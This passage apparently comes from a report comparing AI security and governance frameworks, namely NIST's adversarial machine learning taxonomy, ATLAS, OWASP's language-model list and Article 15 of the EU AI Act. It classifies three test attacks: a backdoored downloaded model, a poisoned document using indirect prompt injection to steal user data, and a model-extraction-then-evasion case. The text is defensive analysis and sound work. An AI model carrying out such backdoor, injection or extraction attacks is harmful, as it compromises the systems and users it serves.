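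Kiribuchi and colleagues' mapping to NIST has an omission of this kind. Its rows are the institute's own attack types, and together they cite 22 of the 23 numbered entries in NIST's index, omitting 037, "Training Data Attacks". All but two rows have a NIST entry, so the table looks nearly complete, and a reader would discover the omission only by starting from NIST's index. The two blank rows, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning, are supposed to be attacks that NIST doesn't cover. Yet adversarial fine-tuning seems to be much the same attack as fine-tuning circumvention, which is in NIST's text and diagram but not in its index. Checking a mapping therefore requires reading both frameworks in full and comparing them in both directions.

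### Frameworks that describe different kinds of thing

Even a complete, graded mapping can mislead if the two frameworks have different purposes. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, makes this argument about three documents on AI governance: the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. He finds three differences that no table of matching clauses can remove:

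- *Legal status*: the Act is binding, NIST's framework is voluntary, and an organisation can choose to be certified under the ISO standard.
- *Subject*: the Act regulates particular systems and the people responsible for them, NIST's framework covers the process of managing risk, and the ISO standard covers an organisation's management.
- *Idea of risk*: the Act mostly decides whether a system is high-risk by checking its purpose against a list, while NIST's framework asks the organisation to measure risk in context.

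A bank's credit-scoring model is on the Act's high-risk list, so it would be high-risk in law even if the bank measured the risk under NIST's framework and found it low. An ISO certificate would show that the bank manages its AI in an orderly way, but not that this model meets the legal requirements. The leakage rate from Galdon Clavell and colleagues' single test may be useful evidence under seven frameworks, but each has its own rules about what counts as enough.

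Dhiman's analysis is conceptual, and he hasn't tested his unified scheme in the field. He doesn't discuss taxonomies of attacks, but the second difference applies to them almost unchanged. The table shows how four frameworks would describe the backdoored download.

| Framework | What an entry describes | Closest entry |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's attack taxonomy | A kind of attack | Model poisoning, under supply chain |
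| ATLAS | A step that an attacker takes | Publishing a poisoned model |
| OWASP's list for language models | A weakness in an application | Supply-chain vulnerabilities |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A threat that a provider must address | Model poisoning |

OWASP is an international organisation best known for its list of the ten most serious security problems in web applications. Its 2025 list for applications of language models includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and leaks of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), and it has a separate list for agents. These lists help a small team decide what to defend against first, since it can't defend against everything in a catalogue of a hundred techniques. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise the language-model list as clear and practical, but note that it contains little about what attackers can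 do or how their methods work. The list also wouldn't cover the door camera, which doesn't use a language model.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act has the shortest list. It requires providers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (which it also calls model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws, which are weaknesses rather than attacks. The Act defines model poisoning as tampering with pre-trained components used in training, which leaves out much of what NIST means by the term, such as malicious updates in federated learning. It doesn't name prompt injection. A lawyer could argue that hidden instructions are inputs designed to make a model err, or that using them to steal data is a confidentiality attack, but both readings are open to dispute.

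These duties were due to apply to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but Dhiman reports that amendments agreed in May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. A mapping that records which attacks a law names should therefore also record when the law applies.

### The three test cases under NIST

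| Test case | System type and stage | Goal | Capabilities | Index entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored download | Predictive, training | Integrity | Control of the training data or model, and of the test data | 051, and perhaps 021, 023 or 026 |
| Poisoned document | Generative, deployment | Privacy and integrity | Resource control | 015, and perhaps 036 or 039 |
| Copied detector: making the copy | Predictive, deployment | Privacy | Query access | 031 |
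| Copied detector: evading the original | Predictive, deployment | Integrity | Test data control | 022, and perhaps 025 |

The capabilities describe the backdoored download well. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, so the capabilities cover both the tampering and the visitor's picture. The index is less helpful. The company knows that the model came from outside, which points to 051. An investigator who learned that the supplier had used mislabelled pictures could choose 023 instead, and one who found that the supplier had edited the weights could choose 026. All three would be right, so the taxonomy does poorly on exclusivity, and people who know different facts will classify the same attack differently.

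The NIST taxonomy fits the poisoned document better than most of the schemes based on predictive models do. Its category of resource control covers attackers who can change material that a model will read while it runs, as this attacker did. Vassilev and colleagues give the theft of a user's information through indirect prompt injection as an example of a privacy attack. The attack also violates integrity, but indirect prompt injection (015) appears under both headings, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between numbers. The names of two other entries, "leaking information from user interactions" (036) and "compromising connected resources" (039), could also describe the case. Kiribuchi and colleagues put all three entries under prompt injection.

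The copied detector again needs two entries. For the second step, an analyst must decide whether to record the evasion as black-box, as it is for the original, or white-box, as it is for the copy. Vassilev and colleagues discuss such attacks in a separate, unnumbered section on how adversarial examples transfer between models. They also say that preventing model extraction can reduce later attacks that depend on knowledge of the model. The detector's owner needs this advice when deciding whether to limit queries, but it is in the text on extraction, and the index has no link from extraction (031) to evasion (022).
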